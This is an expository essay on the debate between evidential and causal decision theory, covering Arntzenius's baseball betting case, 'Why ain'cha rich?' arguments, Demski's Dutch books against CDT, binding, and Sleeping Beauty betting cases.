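The Red Sox bet pays $1 more than the Yankees bet after either announcement, but averaged over all games, the Yankees bet pays $1.40 more per game. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because a bettor who backs the Yankees hears the winning announcement nine times as often as one who backs the Red Sox.

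Wells accepts the objection and explains it by the timing of EDT's advice. EDT recommends the Red Sox bet only after the announcement, when Mary already expects that bet to do better, so it never tells her to make a bet that she expects at the time to do worse. Arntzenius's comparison appears to show otherwise only because it combines the advice she gets after the announcement with the expectations she had before it.

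Newcomb's problem contains the same reversal. In the small version, taking both boxes pays $1 more whether the first box is full or empty, yet one-boxers average $7 more overall. A defender of EDT therefore has to explain why we should sort Mary's bets by the announcement but not Newcomb choices by the contents of the first box. Ahmed answers in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence at the time of choice. Mary knows what the predictor said, while the person facing the boxes does not know whether the first box is full. The same answer deals with the version in which players can see into both boxes.

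In the blog post *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Schwarz grants that followers of EDT don't foreseeably do worse in this sense, but asks why this sense should be the one that matters. Using it means judging a decision theory by the expected payoff of its recommendations at the time of choice, calculated with ordinary conditional probabilities. This only tests whether the theory agrees with EDT. On this reading, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument has EDT as one of its premises.

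Without such a premise, the argument rests only on the fact that one-boxers end up rich and two-boxers poor, and by the same reasoning Mary's losses count against EDT. Schwarz also describes a dinner for decision theorists at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters' better meals are no evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options.

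Schwarz would count two people as facing the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same. In Newcomb's problem, that means comparing people whose boxes have the same contents, and two-boxers then always get more money. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify sorting people this way without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says the same is true of Ahmed's way of sorting them, and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

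Schwarz's standard is also less decisive in the baseball case than in Newcomb's problem, because which bet is better depends on who wins. The Yankees bet pays $2 more than the Red Sox bet if the Yankees win and $4 less if the Red Sox win. One still has to weight these differences by how often each team wins to find that the Yankees bet is $1.40 better on average.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) instead compares what the same agent would earn if she followed different theories. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much her theory influences the prediction. With prizes of $10 and $1, she earns more by following EDT if doing so makes the box more than ten percentage points likelier to be full. If her theory has no effect on the prediction, she earns more by following CDT. The comparison is clearer for Mary because her theory does not influence the games.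 If she switched to always backing the Yankees, the announcements would change but the results of the games would not, and she would be $1.40 a game better off.

Arntzenius doesn't need a neutral way of sorting the bets, since he was only rebutting the wealth argument. Anyone who counts the one-boxers' winnings without regard to what they knew has to count Mary's losses too. A defender of EDT can avoid this by adopting Ahmed's standard, but the wealth argument then gives a two-boxer no independent reason to switch to one-boxing.

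### Later cases against EDT

Wells first tries to fix the baseball case. Before the series begins, the bettor may pay a small fee to silence the predictor. A follower of EDT who foresees how she would react to the announcements pays the fee and then bets on the Yankees in every game. She would end up slightly poorer than a causal bettor who bet the same way without paying. But a causal bettor who understands her own reasoning knows that her preference for the Yankees would become unstable once she heard that she will lose. So she also pays the fee and ends up no richer than the follower of EDT.

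Wells therefore builds a new case, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, so paying looks absurd. A predictor then guesses whether you will pay. If the box holds the check and he expects you to take it for free, he turns a light on. If it holds the invoice and he expects you to pay, he leaves the light off. Otherwise, he tosses a coin to decide whether to turn it on. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

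Wells calculates what each choice is worth to a follower of EDT, assuming that the predictor is 99% reliable:

| What she has seen | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2,000 | 1,000 |
| Light on | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Light off | −3,700 | −3,900 |

If she looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees, because paying is evidence of a better combination of prediction and contents. She knows this beforehand, so she pays the $2,000 fee, then takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains an average of $1,000. The coin gives both of them the same chance of a check, so Wells concludes that the difference in wealth does reflect on the theories.

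This avoids the baseball case's problem with announcements, since the light doesn't indicate whether the agent's own choice will succeed. It also avoids mixing two points in time, because the follower of EDT can foresee her average loss when she pays the fee. She would do better if she could bind herself to take the box for free after looking. Wells replies that the follower of CDT cannot bind herself either and still does better than the follower of EDT.

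Ahmed (2020) objects that the two agents have different evidence when they decide about the fee, since each knows which theory she will follow afterwards. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, and conclude that the agents do not face the same decision problem. Weatherson points out that this would also undermine the original wealth argument for EDT, because the agents in Newcomb's problem have different credences too. The one-boxer thinks the closed box is full, and the two-boxer thinks it is empty. That is a good reply to anyone who still uses the wealth argument for EDT, though it doesn't show that Wells's version is sound.

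Weatherson's own case removes this difference. A player sees a fair coin land and says "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon cannot see the coin, but it hears what the player says and has almost certainly predicted her strategy correctly. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and signal | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
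| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT can expect an average of 34 if she says "Up" and the demon has predicted it, and 44 if she says "Down", so she says "Down". Her signals reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from the signal and has to guess at random, and the average payoff is 127. Arntzenius's theory agrees with EDT here, so its followers would also average 42.

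The players have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails, so Ahmed's complaint about Wells does not apply. Ahmed's standard of foreseeability can still be used to defend EDT. After tails, "Down" has the better expected return, and after heads both players say the same thing. The follower of EDT earns less because the demon can read her signal when the coin lands heads, and that loss is foreseeable only before the toss. Weatherson concludes only that defenders of EDT cannot consistently use the wealth argument, not that the case refutes EDT. If the 400 were any positive number below 60, EDT would earn more than Gallow's theory, even though that number does not affect what to do after tails, the only point at which the theories disagree.

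Isaacs and Levinstein want a case that does count against EDT. They find it odd that Arntzenius's predictor forecasts whether bets will win and that his argument concerns only long-run tendencies. In their case, captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture John if it lands tails. He first spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green, and the probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory. He knows that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen red.

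If John doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he pays, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails and his credence falls to about 0.867. A dollar is a small price for that reduction, so EDT recommends paying. These figures come from a version in which the light is bright in one round and dim in the other, which avoids a dispute about how to weigh an experience that John might have twice. On a minority view in that dispute, EDT would not recommend paying in the original version.

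Paying does nothing to prevent torture. Of 1,000 prisoners who never pay, about 500 face torture, and the light flashes red about 1,000 times, 900 of them for prisoners who face torture. Of 1,000 who always pay, about 500 still face torture, but the light flashes red 1,090 times, 945 of them for prisoners who face torture. The proportion of red flashes that go to prisoners who face torture falls from 0.9 to 0.867 only because paying adds 90 flashes that carry no information. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that forecasts your migraines to also send you false alarms, so that each warning is less alarming.

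They call the case an advance on earlier counterexamples because it requires only that John know how he chooses, not an exotic predictor, and because no later decision depends on whether he pays. It is also immune to the "tickle defense", which holds that an agent who notices her own inclinations before acting will no longer treat the act as evidence of what someone predicted. It is the strongest of these cases against EDT. A defender of EDT could still insist on Ahmed's standard and average over occasions of seeing red, since that is all the evidence John has. But John's payments create some of those occasions, so they are a much less plausible population to average over than the bettors who hear a given announcement.

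In an earlier case, the same kind of reasoning leads to a certain loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together lose money whatever happens. A woman in a white room can take a bet that costs 24, and she may face the same offer on another day in a black room. She treats accepting now as strong evidence that she accepts there too. She has a credence of 2/3 that she will pay 48 over the two days and collect 66, a gain of 18, and a credence of 1/3 that she will pay 24 and collect nothing. Her expected gain is 4, so she accepts, and by the same reasoning she would accept in the black room. Together with another bet in the set, this guarantees that she loses money.

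## Demski's Dutch books against causal decision theory

A follower of CDT can also accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. Abram Demski gave an example in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, and replaced it with a more general argument in a 2020 post. Neither post mentions Arntzenius or the baseball case. Like that case, Demski's arguments rely on a foreseeable change in how an agent values an option, but Demski uses this change to argue against CDT.

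### A bet on survival

The 2019 example builds on Death in Damascus, another case from Gibbard and Harper. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death predicted which city he would choose and wrote it in an appointment book. The man dies if the book is right, and Death's predictions are highly reliable.

The man's decision is unstable, like Johnny's, because whichever city he expects to be in, the other looks safer. Demski assumes that a follower of CDT ends up with a credence of 1/2 that he will choose each city, so the follower calculates a 50% chance of surviving in either. A follower of EDT expects to die wherever she goes.

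Demski lets the man add a side bet to his choice of city. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives, so its causal utility is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and he takes it. As soon as he has acted, a bookie offers him 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The man now knows which city he chose, so he is nearly certain that Death is there too, and he accepts.

| | He dies | He survives |
|---|---|---|
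| Bet he takes with his choice | −1 | +2 |
| Bet he takes afterwards | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

He could have refused both bets and lost nothing. Yet he takes the first bet even if he foresees the whole sequence, because he knows that the bookie will offer the later bet either way and that he will accept it. Without the first bet, he would then owe 3 if he survived, a prospect he now values causally at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Taking the first bet replaces that prospect with a certain loss of 0.5. He would prefer to take the first bet and refuse the later one, but he cannot commit himself to refusing.

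CDT satisfies Weak Desire Reflection even here. Suppose the man learns that he chose Damascus. The side bet attached to Damascus falls in value from 0.5 to −1, while the one attached to Aleppo rises to 2, because he would have survived there. Averaged over what he might learn, each bet is still worth 0.5. But he holds only the bet attached to the city he chose, which is always the one that has lost value. Arntzenius's deliberational theory doesn't help him, because its equilibrium is the same credence of 1/2 in each city.

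### A contract on the gap

The commenter Diffractor objected that the trick might work only in unstable cases like this one. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the left of two paths, and would almost never go right unless a cosmic ray had disrupted its workings. Going right lowers its utility by 10, and being hit by a ray lowers it by 1,000. The causal utility of going right is −10, but its expected utility under EDT is about −1,010. To exploit this gap with a side bet like the man's, the bookie must make going right attractive. But then going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray, so the gap would disappear.

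Demski replied by reversing the order of the bets. Before the agent decides, the bookie sells it insurance against going right and being hit. While the agent is deciding, the bookie buys the insurance back for less. This works even if the agent never goes right. Demski asked readers in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* what a general version would have to assume, then based the 2020 argument on this reversal.

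Take any act a whose causal utility, cdt(a), differs from its expected utility under EDT, edt(a). Before the decision, the bookie offers a contract for a price of 2d. It is void unless the agent does a, in which case it pays

s × (cdt(a) − U),

where U is the utility the agent actually gets from the original problem, and s is +1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a) and −1 if it is smaller. At this stage the agent's own act is one more event that he is unsure about, so he values the contract by his ordinary credences, at P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|. If d is small enough, he buys.

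While he is deciding, the bookie offers him d for the contract. Selling is now part of the act he is choosing, so he values it causally. If he does a, the causal expectation of U is cdt(a), so the contract is worth nothing on average. If he does anything else, the contract is void. Either way he prefers to sell, and he has lost d.

Arntzenius's small Newcomb problem gives a numerical instance. Suppose a follower of CDT has a credence of 0.1 that he will take one box. His credence that the first box is full is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so taking one box has a causal utility of 1.8 and an expected utility under EDT of 9. The contract makes these payments:

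| | First box holds $10 | First box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| He takes one box | +8.20 | −1.80 |
| He takes both | 0 | 0 |

Before the decision, he values the contract at 0.1 × (0.9 × 8.20 − 0.1 × 1.80) = $0.72, so he pays $0.40 for it. During the decision, he calculates causally that the contract is worth 0.18 × 8.20 − 0.82 × 1.80 = $0 if he takes one box. He then sells it for $0.20, for a net loss of $0.20 whatever is in the boxes.

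### How much the contract assumes

The argument works only if the act has a nonzero probability, since otherwise nobody would pay for the contract. The loss shrinks with that probability, so Demski grants that a discrepancy about a very unlikely act may matter little. The bookie uses only the agent's own values for cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), and so needs no information the agent lacks.

A two-boxer can object that he knows he will take both boxes, so his credence in taking one is zero, and that the two theories agree about the value of taking both. Demski accepts that the argument does not apply to such an agent, but replies that realistic agents are rarely certain what they will do. A decision theory should also give good advice to people who do not always follow it.

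One commenter asked where the 0.1 comes from. Suppose it reflects slips, in which the agent intends to take both boxes but his hand takes one. He sells the contract as part of what he intends, so when he slips, he still has it, and it is then worth $7.20 to him on average. Overall, he gains −0.40 + 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 7.20 = $0.50, so buying was sensible and there is no Dutch book. Demski replies that this defends the agent but not CDT, which would still recommend selling in every case. That reply concedes a lot, because the original charge was that followers of CDT lose money. The argument is stronger in Death in Damascus, where CDT itself leaves the agent unsure what he will do.

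Demski also assumes that adding the bets leaves the probabilities of the original acts unchanged. Since the contract pays only if the agent does a, owning it might affect whether he does a. Demski suggests making the stakes too small to sway the agent, but concedes that this is not completely convincing. Standard Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, but their bets usually concern things the agent does not control.

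Demski concludes that the causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act with positive probability. Demski uses "CDT" broadly, for any theory that evaluates acts by asking what would happen if the agent did them, and thinks that a puzzle called Troll Bridge favours a version of CDT with matching expectations over EDT. Traditional two-boxers should still take one box if the causal utility of doing so has to be 9.

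### Two boxes at a dollar each

In his 2019 post, Demski credits correspondence with Caspar Oesterheld, who was working on similar ideas. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case where a causal decision theorist loses money without any contract about his own act. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding the money, so buying loses $0.25 on average, and EDT recommends buying neither.

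A follower of CDT buys a box. At least one box must contain money, because the seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both. For at least one box, then, the buyer's unconditional credence that it is full must be at least 1/2, and buying that box has a causal utility of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn the average loss into a certain one. The prediction is made on Sunday, and the boxes go on sale on Tuesday. On Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he values that purchase at −$0.25, as an onlooker would. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale because a buyer who expected to pay for a refund afterwards might not buy a box.

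A defender of CDT may answer that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, but the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the amount in the boxes. People are about that predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of some 2.2 million. The buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin, but the seller can empty both boxes if she sees him do so. He would then rather buy nothing than choose at random, and his unconditional credences still favour buying a particular box. This case damages CDT more than the contract does, because the loss does not depend on the buyer doubting that he will follow CDT.

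### Mary's price for binding

Mary's preferences about her bets also reverse, and a bookie could try to profit from the reversal. Before the announcement, she knows that she will back the Red Sox unless she is bound to the Yankees. She would pay up to $1.40 a game to be bound, which is the difference in expected value between the two bets. After either announcement, she would pay up to $1 to be released. If the bookie charged $1.30 to bind her and $0.90 to release her, she would spend $2.20 and end up with the bet she was going to make anyway.

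She can avoid this if she knows that she will be able to buy her release. A binding that she will pay to undo is worthless to her, so she declines it. She still loses money on the baseball, but none to the bookie. The man in Damascus can't protect himself this way, because refusing the first bet leaves him exposed to the later one.

Demski's 2020 argument is less secure on this point because the bookie, as Demski describes it, buys back only a contract that the agent holds. An agent who foresees the sale could therefore decline to buy, just as Mary does. The bookie can fix this with the device from 2019, by offering the $0.20 to anyone who takes on the contract's obligations, whether or not he owns the contract. In the Newcomb example, an agent who has not bought the contract expects to accept that offer, and beforehand he values accepting it at $0.20 − $0.72 = −$0.52. Buying the contract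 first limits his loss to $0.20.

A defender of EDT might also point out that Mary changes her mind when she learns something, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to change the box buyer's view of the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who list the baseball case among EDT's inconsistencies over time, think that an intervening event makes such inconsistencies easier to defend. But Demski rejects a similar excuse for the contract, arguing that even if the agent learned something before selling, he should not have bought a bet that he was sure to sell back whatever he learned. This standard, which is close to what Weak Desire Reflection requires, also counts against Mary's change of mind, because either announcement would cause it.

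### When earlier and later choices agree

Demski nevertheless argues that EDT is dynamically consistent in a large class of problems, meaning that an agent's earlier self never wants her later self to choose differently. Everything she might observe and do can be drawn as a branching tree. If choosing an act at one point affects only what happens further along that branch, then, from the start of the tree, the choice contributes its expected utility at that point multiplied by the probability of getting there. This multiplication does not change which act is best, so the earlier and later selves agree.

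The argument applies when payoffs depend on the acts the agent performs, but fails when they depend on her policy, including what she would do after observations she never makes. According to Demski, it therefore applies to Newcomb's original problem but not to the version with transparent boxes.

Mary's case also falls outside it, although Demski does not discuss her case. Her payoff in each game depends only on her bet and the result, but what she hears depends on how she would respond. She is nine times as likely to hear "you will win" if her policy is to always back the Yankees as she is if her policy is to always back the Red Sox, so the branches of her tree have no fixed probabilities to multiply by.

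Suppose instead that Mary heard "you will lose" in 90% of games under either policy, and the announcement was still always true. Backing the Yankees would average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −1.7, and backing the Red Sox would average 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7. The Red Sox bet would be a dollar better both before and after the announcement, so Mary would never change her mind. This would no longer be the same baseball series, because her bets would have to affect the games.

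A small change can also take Newcomb's problem out of the class. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow multiplies the prizes in the small version by ten and has a follower of EDT choose for an orphan called Oliver, who can see into the boxes. If she does not know what he sees, she takes one box, which she values at $90. If he tells her, she will take both, which she values at $20 before he tells her. So she would pay $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from telling her, although she is choosing only for his benefit.

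### Whether inability to bind is an excuse

Mary would not need to pay anyone if she could bind herself. In a 2004 paper with Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Arntzenius argued that some losses happen because the agent lacks this ability, and that they do not discredit the agent's decision theory. In one of their examples, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She will be expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each extra piece is worth having whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all.

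Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, formulates their view as the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This principle would undo Arntzenius's baseball argument. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before the announcement and earn as much as the causal bettor. CDT's followers would still end up poorer in a Newcomb problem if the prediction was made before they were born, since no commitment of theirs could affect it, so the wealth argument would favour EDT again.

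Meacham rejects the principle. Giving an agent the option of binding herself puts her in a different decision problem, and doing well there does not excuse doing badly in the original one. Doing well there would be a good excuse if every theory led unbound agents to the same losses, but not every theory does. Meacham describes a "cohesive" rule that tells an agent to follow the strategy that looked best by her initial credences, whether or not she committed to it. Under this rule, Mary would back the Yankees in every game.

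One drawback of the rule is that, after either announcement, Mary would make the bet that she expected to leave her a dollar worse off. Meacham also acknowledges that someone following an evidential version of the rule would take only one box when both are transparent. An alcoholic following it would go to a bar because going there and not drinking is the best strategy, even if he expected to drink.

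Gallow sides with Arntzenius and his co-authors in defending CDT against a similar charge of exploitability. An agent who cannot bind herself resembles several people making separate decisions, and a series of individually rational choices can leave them all worse off. Gallow calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons and accepts that anyone who offers this defence must give up Wells's argument against EDT. The defence would also excuse Mary. It helps less with the two boxes at a dollar each, because a follower of CDT already expects to lose from a single purchase.

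### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The bets offered in the white and black rooms are part of the Dutch book against followers of EDT in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

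| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 on each day |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

A follower of CDT takes the first bet but declines the others. When she wakes in a white room, her credence that Tuesday's room is the opposite colour is 2/3, so a bet costing 24 has an expected return of only 22. A follower of EDT accepts because she treats her choice as evidence that she also accepts in the black room. Conitzer traces the EDT follower's mistake to a biased selection of cases. Waking in a white room rules out the case in which she sees only a black room and a grey one, the only case in which accepting in the black room loses money.

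Beauty could avoid the loss by not treating her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that one can stipulate that a brain scan has shown that the colour does not affect her decisions. Although the payoffs depend only on what she does, Demski's consistency argument does not apply to her, because it relies on a history of observations and acts that she has partly forgotten. The same bets also work without forgetting, against two psychological twins who share a bank account and cannot communicate.

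In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" hold that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2, and "thirders" that it should be 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock devised bets on which a halfer who follows CDT loses 5 units however the coin lands. A halfer who follows EDT declines the bet offered on waking, because she expects to lose it twice if the coin landed tails. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) therefore defends the halfer's credence and argues that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem.

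*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives a set of bets against thirders who follow CDT in a generalized version of the problem. Together with Hitchcock's bets, they guarantee a loss for a follower of CDT whether she is a halfer or a thirder. According to the paper, this happens because CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her choice. The same feature helps the causal bettor at baseball. After he hears that he will lose, he still counts the dollar he would win if he backed the Yankees and they won, so he keeps betting on the better team.
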